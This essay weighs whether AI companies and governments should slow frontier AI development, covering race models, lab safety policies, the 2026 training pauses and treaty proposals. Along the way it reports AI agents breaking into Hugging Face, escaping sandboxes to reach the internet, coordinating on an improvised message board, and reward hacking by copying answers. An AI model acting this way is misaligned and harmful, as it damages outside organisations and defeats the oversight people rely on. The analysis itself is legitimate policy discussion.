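In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an internal team had earlier seen agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* dates these observations to late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert that responders traced to the message board, and the on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have led to an earlier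 response.

OpenAI also found that it had sometimes trained the behaviour it was trying to prevent. When the tools they were supposed to use did not work, some agents got round the limits of their environment, and training rewarded them for completing the task. In one case, an agent copied the answer it was meant to work out and received the reward.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that later tests suggest the safeguards on the company's public products would have prevented the break-in. If so, OpenAI already had an adequate defence but was not using it where it was needed. Competition did not obviously force these choices. Stopping one evaluation in June would have been a small disruption compared with the training pauses that followed, and no rival's progress required staff to treat the May observations as minor.

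Competition may still have contributed indirectly. People who are rushing to finish a model have less time to investigate a strange result, and their managers may reward them for finishing. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar disclosures by three companies besides OpenAI. Anthropic said on 30 July that its systems had hacked three organisations, Meta reported an intrusion on 5 August, and Google said on 18 September that its Gemini AI had broken into three companies in May. One careless management team cannot fully explain similar accidents at four leading developers within months. All four may have been rushing too much, or none of them may yet have known how to contain agents this capable. OpenAI's account fits both explanations, since its staff misjudged the danger but were also dealing with behaviour few people had seen before.

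The AI system mainly responsible for the incident at Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI used only internally. A company can therefore endanger others with a system it never releases, and several companies can do so at once. This makes decisions about internal testing more important than they appear in theoretical models of an AI race where the danger begins when someone wins.

### Anthropic's dropped pause commitment

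Anthropic had already conceded in February that competition limited what it could promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework from 2023, had committed it to pause development if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. The company dropped that commitment in version 3.0.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the risk depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible companies would lose their ability to do safety research. The policy adds that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors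 are blazing ahead".

Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in its announcement. It said that the old capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Anthropic also thought that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve, and cited a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Even without rivals, Anthropic would have had trouble deciding when to pause and what to do before resuming.

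Under the new policy, whether Anthropic delays a model depends on its competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model, it will delay the model for as long as safety requires or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the relevant competitors can make a strong case that their own models are safe, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, delaying if necessary. Anthropic does not commit to delay in a close race against careless rivals, which is the most dangerous case. The policy is similar to the rule in the race model, where the leader's safety depends on its lead. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still includes the appendix with these commitments.

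GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* stresses that the company did not lower any existing safeguards. Critics are more worried about whether promises can be trusted. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi says that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider every lab's safety commitments worthless. Their concern is reasonable, because a commitment to pause was meant to hold even when pausing would set the company back. But Anthropic may have been right that it could not keep the old promise, in which case rivals and governments were better off knowing.

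### The pauses of 2026

Later in the year, both companies slowed down anyway:

| Announced | Company | Action | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Paused some training of its most advanced models for two weeks, and larger runs until 28 August | The Hugging Face break-in and the need for safer training |
| September | OpenAI | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | Safety and security work |
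| September | OpenAI | Shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour |
| November | Anthropic | Delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks | A higher standard of alignment and security |

OpenAI's first slowdown involved a new model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. OpenAI expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. When OpenAI announced further pauses on 18 August, its main rival, Anthropic, did not follow. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that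 Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its own safety measures were good enough to continue, and that both companies were preparing to go public.

OpenAI used the pause to isolate its training systems better, expand monitoring and raise its standards for alignment. It then gave its models very difficult tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face break-in, along with an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that had taken part in the break-in, attempted an attack in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from the pause, since OpenAI also credits alignment work that began long before it.

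The September pause followed another escape. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model had got round security safeguards to reach the internet. OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". On 28 September, weeks after judging Astra safe enough to release, the company halted the rollout of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU reports that OpenAI researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

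Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining is the best evidence that a company can act without an accident prompting it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks very substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the pause would use up half of it. Anthropic announced the pause 11 days after its stock market debut, when new shareholders might have wanted speed.

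The delay also has limits. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic will make up some of the lost time by continuing smaller research projects, though Amodei says the company will extend the delay if security has not improved enough by January. Six weeks would add only about 12 per cent to a year's research, far less than the doubling that Asha expected to make a large difference.

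These pauses are strong evidence that competition leaves companies some choice, but weaker evidence that a company would accept a large loss for safety. Information about the losses from pausing comes mostly from the companies themselves, and Anthropic slowed down only after its main rival had paused training and shelved a model. A company also has selfish reasons to prevent an accident that people can trace to it. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and other states had asked the company to preserve documents. The race model leaves out this pressure because the only accident it includes is a disaster that is equally bad for everyone. Liability could make companies more careful about failures they expect to survive, but it is a poor deterrent against a catastrophe that would leave nobody to sue them.

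### When one company holds back

Even if companies are free to slow down, doing so may achieve nothing. The replacement argument is that someone will build the dangerous system anyway, so a careful company that abstains only leaves the work to a less careful one. Anthropic gave this reason for dropping its commitment.

The race model only partly supports the argument. If one of two teams withdraws, the other has no competitor and chooses complete safety. With three or more teams, the result depends on the gaps between their capabilities. Suppose the enmity is 1 and the capabilities are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.7. The leader's safety level is 0.2, but if it withdraws, the next team leads by only 0.1 and chooses a safety level of 0.1. If the third team's capability were 0.3 instead, the new leader would be ahead by 0.5 and would choose a safety level of 0.5. When capabilities are random, as Armstrong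 and colleagues assume, the two gaps are equally large on average, so the leader's withdrawal leaves the average risk unchanged.

Withdrawal is harmful on average only if the rivals are less careful by nature. Suppose a careful company's system has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, a careless rival's has a 3 per cent chance, and only one of them will build such a system. If the rival is certain to build it when the careful company withdraws, withdrawal raises the risk by one percentage point. Withdrawal lowers the risk if there is more than a one in three chance that the rival would hold back too.

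The calculation changes if both companies would build their systems anyway, as incidents at four developers suggest they might. The combined risk is then about 5 per cent, and the careful company's withdrawal lowers it to 3 per cent. Anthropic could reply that its safety research and example make its rivals more careful. If the rival's system would have a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe without that influence, withdrawal would leave the total risk at about 5 per cent. The argument depends heavily on how much companies affect one another's conduct, and there is some evidence that they do.

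Within a few months of Anthropic's first policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks. Anthropic says that some companies also introduced filters against help with biological weapons, and that California, New York and the European Union began to require developers to publish such frameworks. This supports the view that leading companies set norms. But the practices that spread required fairly little sacrifice, and Anthropic itself says it could introduce its safeguards at reasonable cost. A company that adopts a rival's safety framework may still be unwilling to match a six-week delay.

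The record on pauses is less clear. Anthropic did not match OpenAI's pause in August. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the company was open to slowing down alongside other leading labs, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). Anthropic announced its own delay in November. Later that day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on superintelligence but did not announce a matching delay. This sequence looks like the beginning of a norm, but each company may have been responding only to its own models.

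Both companies say they are willing to slow down if others do, but whether that is enough depends on how much they have to lose by coming second. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) shows how to calculate this for two countries, and the same reasoning applies to companies. The winner is uncertain, and a side that races gains speed but accepts some danger, which the paper sets at 15 per cent. A side's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if it loses safely, so W measures the advantage of winning.

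Suppose the two sides are evenly matched, a side that races alone wins 80 per cent of the time, and only the winner's precautions matter. The expected payoffs are then:

| Choice | Small advantage (W = 0.2) | Large advantage (W = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Race while the other holds back | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Both race | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Hold back while the other races | 0.74 | 0.34 |

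If winning brings a large advantage, each company does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. A voluntary promise to hold back then means little. If the advantage is small, each company would race if it expected the other to, but not otherwise. In that case, a leader that visibly slows down could lead its rival to hold back too, and so could any measure that lets companies check on each other.

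OpenAI seems to believe that the industry is, or could be, in this more hopeful position. It published its perplexity measurements as a step towards a common standard, despite their commercial sensitivity. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, September 2026) described the company as wanting somebody else to impose a slower pace. Amodei wants legislation because he doubts that voluntary measures can bind everyone. His doubt is reasonable. Two companies that trust each other could slow down together and still lose their lead to a third, and Amodei estimates that the best Chinese models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind.

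## Governments: limits on AI and the pace of development

A government can make every AI company in its territory slow down, while a company that slows down can't force its competitors to follow. A few governments acting together could slow nearly every company able to train frontier AI. People who think governments' choices matter most usually also argue that the risk depends mainly on whether, and how soon, anyone builds AI powerful enough to escape human control. If nobody builds such a system, humanity doesn't need to solve alignment or trust the people who run AI companies. Delaying it by ten years would give researchers that much longer to prepare.

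A limit on future systems would do little about models that criminals already have, so the argument fits loss of control better than misuse.

### The case for a halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has studied the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers adjust billions of numbers until an AI system performs well, rather than writing its goals, and that nobody can tell from those numbers what goals it has acquired. In their view, a system much more intelligent than people would have options it never had in training, and its goals would then differ from what its developers intended. It would have reason to take resources that people need to live, and people could not stop it or try again.

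Yudkowsky and Soares argue that who builds the system makes almost no difference, because even the most careful company would use the same methods. They therefore want an international agreement not to build it.

Whether a halt is the main factor depends largely on how much developers can reduce the risk by being careful. Suppose a superintelligence had a 90 per cent chance of killing everyone if its developer was careful and a 99 per cent chance if not. Greater care would lower the risk by 9 percentage points, while a halt would remove all 99. If the figures were 2 and 20 per cent instead, greater care would remove 18 of the 20 points, and a halt would remove only 2 more. Someone can therefore accept that a halt would work and still think that greater care would achieve most of the same benefit with less sacrifice.

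Yudkowsky and Soares propose a strict halt. They would move all computing power capable of training stronger AI to places international observers can monitor, and they suggest that no one should own even nine of the best chips of 2024 without monitoring. They would ban research into more efficient training methods, and they accept that states might have to destroy an illegal data centre by force. MIRI researchers also drafted a treaty in 2025 for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would limit the scale of training and track chips, but leave people free to use existing AI. The drafters thought it would work technically if states adopted it then, but conceded that the political will did not exist.

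The idea has some public support. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that more than 50,000 people had signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a moratorium on superintelligence. Officials have been harder to persuade. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* (2025), a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes policymakers who think the companies have their AI under control, and people in the industry who think regulation will fix the problem.

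### The case for slowing down

Anthropic's chief executive makes a weaker case in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that two developments had convinced him that companies must improve their models more slowly. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents would do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

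Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models then could not deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, and studying them to learn about alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models show the behaviour that worries researchers, so he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He wants companies to spend that time on alignment, interpretability, testing and more reliable day-to-day operations, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*.

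His plan has three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, as some bank supervisors have at banks today. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

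Employees of the leading companies had made an even more modest request in July. Their open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Willison counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they reasoned that no single company or country can slow things down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described growing agreement on this point within the industry.

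The signatories wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026), but they did not ask for a slowdown now, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Even someone who thinks a slowdown today would be a mistake can want that option. The signatories also wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools for it (quoted in Fortune, 2026), and these take time to build. If a crisis came before the tools were ready, governments would have to choose between an improvised ban and doing nothing.

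Amodei disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mostly about how hard alignment is. In the earlier example, where solving alignment takes 1, 10 or 1,000 units of effort, an extra year or two of research could be decisive if it takes 10 units but almost useless if it takes 1,000. Amodei rejects a pause partly because he fears authoritarian states, and Thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone.

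### When delay lowers the risk

Delaying advanced AI may not make humanity safer overall, because other dangers remain in the meantime. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) compares these risks using Bostrom's distinction between state risks and step risks. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike or nuclear war, builds up for as long as humanity remains vulnerable to it. A step risk comes from a single transition, such as the creation of the first superintelligence. Each year of delay adds a year of state risk, but it may reduce the step risk if people use the time to prepare. McAleese assumes that an aligned superintelligence would protect humanity from most other dangers, so delay also postpones that protection.

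He guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would lower this by about 1 percentage point. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, he put the state risks from natural disasters, nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage at a total of about 0.003 points a year. On these figures, a year's delay prevents about 300 times as much risk as it adds, and McAleese concluded that state risk alone would hardly matter even over 1,000 years.

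The risks from other new technologies are a stronger reason to hurry. Ord's estimates for engineered pandemics and other human-made dangers total about 8 per cent over the century, close to his 10 per cent for AI. These are step risks too, and an aligned superintelligence might help humanity through them if it came first. Spread evenly over a century, they would add about 0.08 percentage points a year, some 25 times the state risk.

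Delay is worthwhile only while it lowers AI risk by more than other existential dangers add. Suppose AI risk is 20 per cent and each year of delay cuts it by a twentieth of its current level, while all other existential dangers add 0.1 percentage points a year. The first year of delay then lowers AI risk by 1 point and adds 0.1 points of other risk. If AI risk is only 1 per cent, the first year lowers it by 0.05 points and still adds 0.1, so delay makes humanity less safe. The two effects are equal when AI risk is 2 per cent, a level it would take about 45 years to reach from 20 per cent.

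Whether delay helps at all depends as much on how fast AI risk falls as on how large it is. If the risk started at 20 per cent but fell by only one two-hundredth of its value each year, the first year of delay would reduce it by 0.1 percentage points, for no net gain. McAleese says his own rate is a guess. A pause without any safety research might have no benefit.

The timing of the delay also matters. McAleese expects alignment research to become more relevant as AI gets closer to superintelligence, because researchers can then study the methods that developers will use. This supports Amodei's view that a year now is worth more than a year in 2023. But McAleese also expects researchers to solve the easier problems first, so they may achieve less in a fifth extra year than in the first.

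A pause can do harm if it stops training but not chip production. Computing would get cheaper during the pause, so many more organisations could afford to build a dangerous system when it ended. McAleese calls this a hardware overhang, and thinks the larger number of competitors would make a race worse and leave more projects without proper safety teams. He suggests slowing hardware progress as well.

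### People who would die waiting

These calculations include only existential risk, but delaying AI would also mean that people die of diseases it might have helped to cure. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years.

Nick Bostrom examines this drawback in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), considering only the interests of people already alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Without superintelligence, everyone now alive will die, mostly of old age. If an aligned superintelligence could prevent that, existing people might accept a surprisingly high risk. Someone with 40 years left who could instead live another 1,000 would gain expected years of life from any gamble with more than a 4 per cent chance of success.

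Even so, in many versions of Bostrom's model, humanity does best by moving quickly until it has the capability and then pausing briefly before full deployment, when safety work is most productive. He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

The earlier example can show how much this changes the answer, if we ignore other existential risks and assume that an aligned superintelligence would save everyone still alive when it arrived. About 0.75 per cent of the people alive today die each year. If AI risk is 20 per cent, a year's delay raises the chance of success from 80 to 81 per cent, which slightly outweighs the deaths during that year. If AI risk is 10 per cent, the gain is too small to outweigh them. The break-even level of AI risk is about 13 per cent, compared with 2 per cent when only existential risk counted. Starting from 20 per cent, people who cared only about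 those now alive would wait about eight years instead of 45.

One objection is that Bostrom leaves out people not yet born, who make up most of what humanity would lose through extinction. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom calculated that someone who counts all future lives equally should accept a delay of more than 10 million years to lower existential risk by one percentage point. The two papers don't contradict each other, because they start from different views about who counts. People may also care more about what happens to their grandchildren, or to humanity in general, than about living for a thousand years. Treating a life 25 times as long as worth 25 times as much is also a large assumption, so Bostrom tries versions in which extra years are worth progressively less.

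His paper gives good reason to take the harms of delay into account, but it is a weak argument against a delay of a year or two. Even on the narrow view, a delay that short is worthwhile if the risk is as high as 20 per cent and the time is used well.

### How a state could impose limits

Governments can limit AI most directly by controlling computing power, which is much harder to hide than an algorithm stored on a memory stick. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them, and the largest data centres use as much electricity as a city. Governments can therefore track who buys chips, restrict their export and inspect the data centres that use them.

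A limit on computing weakens as algorithms improve. Suppose a government caps training runs at a thousandth of the computing that a dangerous system requires. If better methods halve that requirement every eight months, the cap becomes useless after about ten halvings, which takes nearly seven years. If automated research cuts the halving time to two months, the cap lasts only 20 months. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban some research as well, although such a ban is far harder to enforce and to reconcile with free inquiry.

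Licensing gives a government more control over what companies build. A developer would need permission to train or release a model above some threshold, and would have to show officials that the model was safe. But if no test could reliably reveal hidden goals, officials would have to either approve models on weak evidence or refuse them all, which would amount to a halt.

Governments can require audits without having officials approve each model. Amodei's outline for legislation has five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and measures to control the pace of frontier development. The first three mainly help outsiders find out what a company is doing, while the last two would restrict it. Thezvi supports the audits but doubts that they will constrain companies, since a company could comply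 by writing a report just to satisfy the law. He says that Anthropic already has one safety framework for a California law and another that is its real policy. He also reports that evaluators have not received the full access that companies promised, partly because companies want to protect their intellectual property.

Courts impose liability after something goes wrong. Amodei wants AI companies to pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they followed every regulation. He and thezvi agree that liability is necessary but insufficient. Liability gives companies a reason to take care without requiring officials to know in advance which precautions are best, but it slows development only if companies expect to pay damages for moving too fast.

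A treaty could extend any of these limits across borders. Countries that distrust one another would need a way to check compliance, and counting chips is easier than verifying a promise to train responsibly. Controlling computing power is therefore central to most plans for a halt, even though computing power is a crude measure of danger.

### What governments have done

The US government has already restricted access to companies' newest models. According to Fortune, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, because officials judged that the model's capabilities were similar to those of Anthropic's models. This is the best evidence that a government can act quickly. But these measures restricted who could use finished models, and did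 not stop either company from training the next one.

The European Union has broader formal powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which require developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, require the developer to restrict its availability on the European market or withdraw it, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. It has the least influence over a model that a company trains outside the EU and uses only internally, like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

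Some American states have acted without waiting for Congress. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Illinois legislators have taken up a frontier AI bill, SB 315. Such laws could help governments learn about dangerous behaviour earlier, but publishing a framework does not oblige a company to slow down. Amodei and thezvi oppose a federal law that would stop states from going further.

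The main new federal measure is voluntary. In September, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of protection. Companies monitor their models and keep them from hacking other systems, an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor checks them again, and a committee of the company's board receives the results. The accord names no official auditor and sets no common method of testing. It may make accidents less likely if companies take it seriously, but it doesn't limit what they can build.

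The United States and China have also begun to talk. After Trump and Xi Jinping met in September, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of superintelligence and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026). On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to share ways of testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). According to Bessent, the two presidents agreed nine days later that AI should not take major military action on its own (*Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, Rediff, 2026).

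An incident channel could stop one country from mistaking an escaped AI system for an attack by the other. In the Los Angeles Times article *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026), Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who correctly predicted a hotline, said its usefulness would depend on who staffs it and how much priority each government gives it. Neither country has agreed to train smaller models or delay training.

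### What governments are likely to do

The American and Chinese governments could probably halt frontier training for a while if they acted together, because they have authority over the leading developers and the United States has considerable influence over the supply of chips. However, they seem unlikely to do so.

Before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and ruled out negotiating limits. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports that he told a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in November that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Bessent favours modest voluntary safeguards, and the Los Angeles Times reports that the administration is divided over how much to regulate.

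Xi says AI must remain under human control, but he also promotes open-source AI and offers to help developing countries build their own capabilities. A treaty that restricted powerful models to a few monitored sites would be hard to reconcile with that policy. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, calling Amodei's proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance.

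Chip controls make the problem harder because they give Chinese leaders a reason to suspect that a safety agreement is another way to hold China back. But they may also keep China further behind, which would give American companies more room to slow down. The United States tightened the controls days before the November summit, and China threatened countermeasures. Both leaders promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that there was no major breakthrough.

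How highly governments rank depends heavily on whether we consider what they could do or what additional effort could persuade them to do. Suppose a halt would lower AI risk from 20 to 5 per cent, and a campaign would raise the chance of a halt by 5 percentage points. The campaign would lower the risk by 0.75 points on average. If the same effort instead raised the chance of a testing law by 40 points, and the law would lower the risk from 20 to 18 per cent, the average reduction would be 0.8 points. Campaigning for the law would therefore be slightly more effective, even though a halt would reduce the risk far more.

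Political limits can change suddenly, however. Few people in early 2026 would have expected executives at rival AI companies to ask for a slower pace, and another accident could change governments' positions too. Trump's current position may not be permanent, but a future president might still be unable to persuade China to join.

### Rivals, evasion and the power to forbid

If some countries slow down and others don't, the result could be worse than no slowdown. Suppose a careful group of countries would build superintelligence now with a 10 per cent risk, and a delay would reduce that to 8 per cent. A rival's system would carry a 20 per cent risk. If the delay gave the rival a one in six chance of finishing first, the average risk would still be 10 per cent, and any higher chance would make the delay harmful.

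Advocates of slowing down reply that the leading countries can choose a delay shorter than their lead. Thezvi thinks Amodei underestimates how far ahead American companies are, and that the danger from China is manageable. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the example's numbers, since they think a careful group's superintelligence would be nearly as deadly as a rival's. On their view, no country would gain by building superintelligence first, and a government that understood this would have a selfish reason to join a halt. But it is hard to persuade governments of this while several of the companies involved deny it.

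Some developers would try to evade a ban with smuggled chips, hidden data centres or work spread across many small sites. A ban can be useful without catching everyone, because a secret project with fewer chips and fewer researchers would probably move more slowly. But a permanent ban would have to do more than slow these projects if the computing needed to build the banned systems keeps falling. Military enforcement, such as bombing a data centre, could start a war. McAleese thinks that war between major powers could increase AI risk by making cooperation harder and encouraging reckless development.

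Another objection is that the power to forbid AI is itself dangerous. An agency that controlled the world's advanced chips could favour certain companies or keep the best systems for its own government, and a permanent global tyranny also counts as an existential catastrophe. Even modest regulation can protect large companies from smaller competitors, and Amodei acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of wanting this. Abuse would be harder if several rival countries did the monitoring, or if the rules applied only to very large clusters. These protections are sensible but would be hardest to maintain in an emergency. The objection is stronger against a plan that lets one government continue developing AI while it stops everyone else than against a ban that applies to all governments.

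### How long human decisions will count

Amodei points out that AI is developing faster than governments act. If AI systems come to do most AI research, people may have little time to influence the result before the systems are too capable to correct.

Suppose a law takes 18 months to write, pass and put into effect. In five years, legislators could try three times and learn from their mistakes, but in two years they could try only once. In one year, only existing legal powers could help, such as the export controls the United States used in 2026. A short period would therefore favour people who can act at once, including company executives. It would also make preparation more valuable, since a government with chip registers and trained inspectors could impose a limit in weeks.

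Nobody knows how long the period is. Automated research may run into limits, because experiments need chips and factories take years to build. Amodei says only that AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it if companies leave the process unchecked. Human decisions might also lose their influence gradually. For example, people might keep control of electricity and chip factories long after they stopped understanding how the best models worked.

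Slowing AI development differs from the other factors because it can lengthen the time people have before AI might escape human control. Suppose AI would escape human control after ten more generations, each taking three months. People would have two and a half years. If every developer had to wait three months before using a new model to build the next, people would have five years. The extra time would help alignment researchers, legislators and careful companies, but only if the wait also applied to developers that didn't want to wait.

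## How the answer changes with the route to catastrophe

Slowing AI down gives people more time before a system escapes their control. That matters less if a terrorist could cause a catastrophe with an AI that obeys perfectly, or if people willingly hand over their economy to AI, gradually. The ranking of research, company conduct and government limits therefore depends on which routes carry most of the risk. For some routes, a fourth candidate is social resilience, meaning a society's ability to absorb damage, recover from it and run its own affairs without depending on AI.

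### Danger from AI that obeys

Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the basic danger is the power that superintelligence would give to whoever uses it, whether or not it ever escapes human control. He concludes that much alignment work, though well meant, may be making catastrophe more likely. His argument has five steps:

1. There may be "recipes for ruin", technologies that are cheap and easy to make and could kill nearly everyone.
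2. Superintelligent AI would find them sooner and let people with little expertise use them.
3. Developers can train their own systems to refuse, but other people will build or modify systems that don't.
4. Alignment makes AI a better product, which attracts investment and brings superintelligence closer.
5. Companies will pay for alignment anyway, so people who want to lower the risk should work on what the market neglects, such as governance and defences against dangerous technologies.

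Nobody yet knows of a recipe for ruin. Nielsen's candidates include a virus that combines the worst traits of known ones, and "mirror" bacteria, which are built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules and which immune systems might therefore fail to recognise. For the second step he cites Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to bring about the apocalypse in the 1990s. By one historian's account, police found that the cult had enough sarin to kill more than four million people, but its attacks killed only dozens. AI could supply the competence that such groups usually lack.

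The third step has some experimental support. The biologist Kevin Esvelt and his colleagues found that a few hundred dollars' worth of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic virus. For the fourth step, Nielsen points to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made ChatGPT polite enough to become a huge commercial success and so helped start the current AI race.

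Nielsen thinks the best reply is that institutions will adapt. Governments can control the equipment for making viruses, companies can screen orders for genetic sequences, and defenders will have AI too. Over the past several thousand years, people have gained enormous destructive power and developed laws and democratic institutions that restrained its use. Nielsen accepts that this will work in the short term, but doubts that institutions can keep up with superintelligence. Defence can also cost far more than attack. Anyone can start a fire for nothing, while the United States spent $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and still lost $55 billion to fires. Those defences do stop fires from threatening the whole country, which supports the reply, but people had millennia to develop them.

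Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and a colleague of Nielsen's, raises a different objection. He argues that if a single superintelligence came to dominate the world, nobody else could use AI to cause ruin, and humanity's future would depend on whether that one system was aligned. Nielsen answers that alignment would still be only part of making the world safe, and that plenty of people will be working on alignment. He also thinks alignment work has probably made a single dominant system less likely, even though it has brought superintelligence closer.

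The fourth and fifth steps are in some tension. If companies would pay for the work anyway, an extra alignment researcher adds little safety but also little speed. Nielsen's advice to work elsewhere still holds, but his claim that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction or something similar more likely becomes harder to defend. He says he desperately hopes that claim is wrong. His argument is also much stronger against research that makes products more attractive than against, say, a test for hidden goals that would give a company reason to delay a release.

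Whether the trade is bad depends on the relative size of the two risks. Suppose an alignment project would halve the risk from misaligned AI but bring dangerous capabilities forward, and each lost year of preparation would add one percentage point to the risk from misuse. If the risk from misaligned AI is 10 per cent, the project is worthwhile unless it takes away more than five years of preparation. If that risk is only 2 per cent, losing one year cancels the benefit.

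### Small harms that add up

Most of Nielsen's scenarios end in a single disaster. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls such risks "decisive" when an extremely capable AI causes the disaster abruptly, and contrasts them with "accumulative" risks. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions weaken society over years, until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

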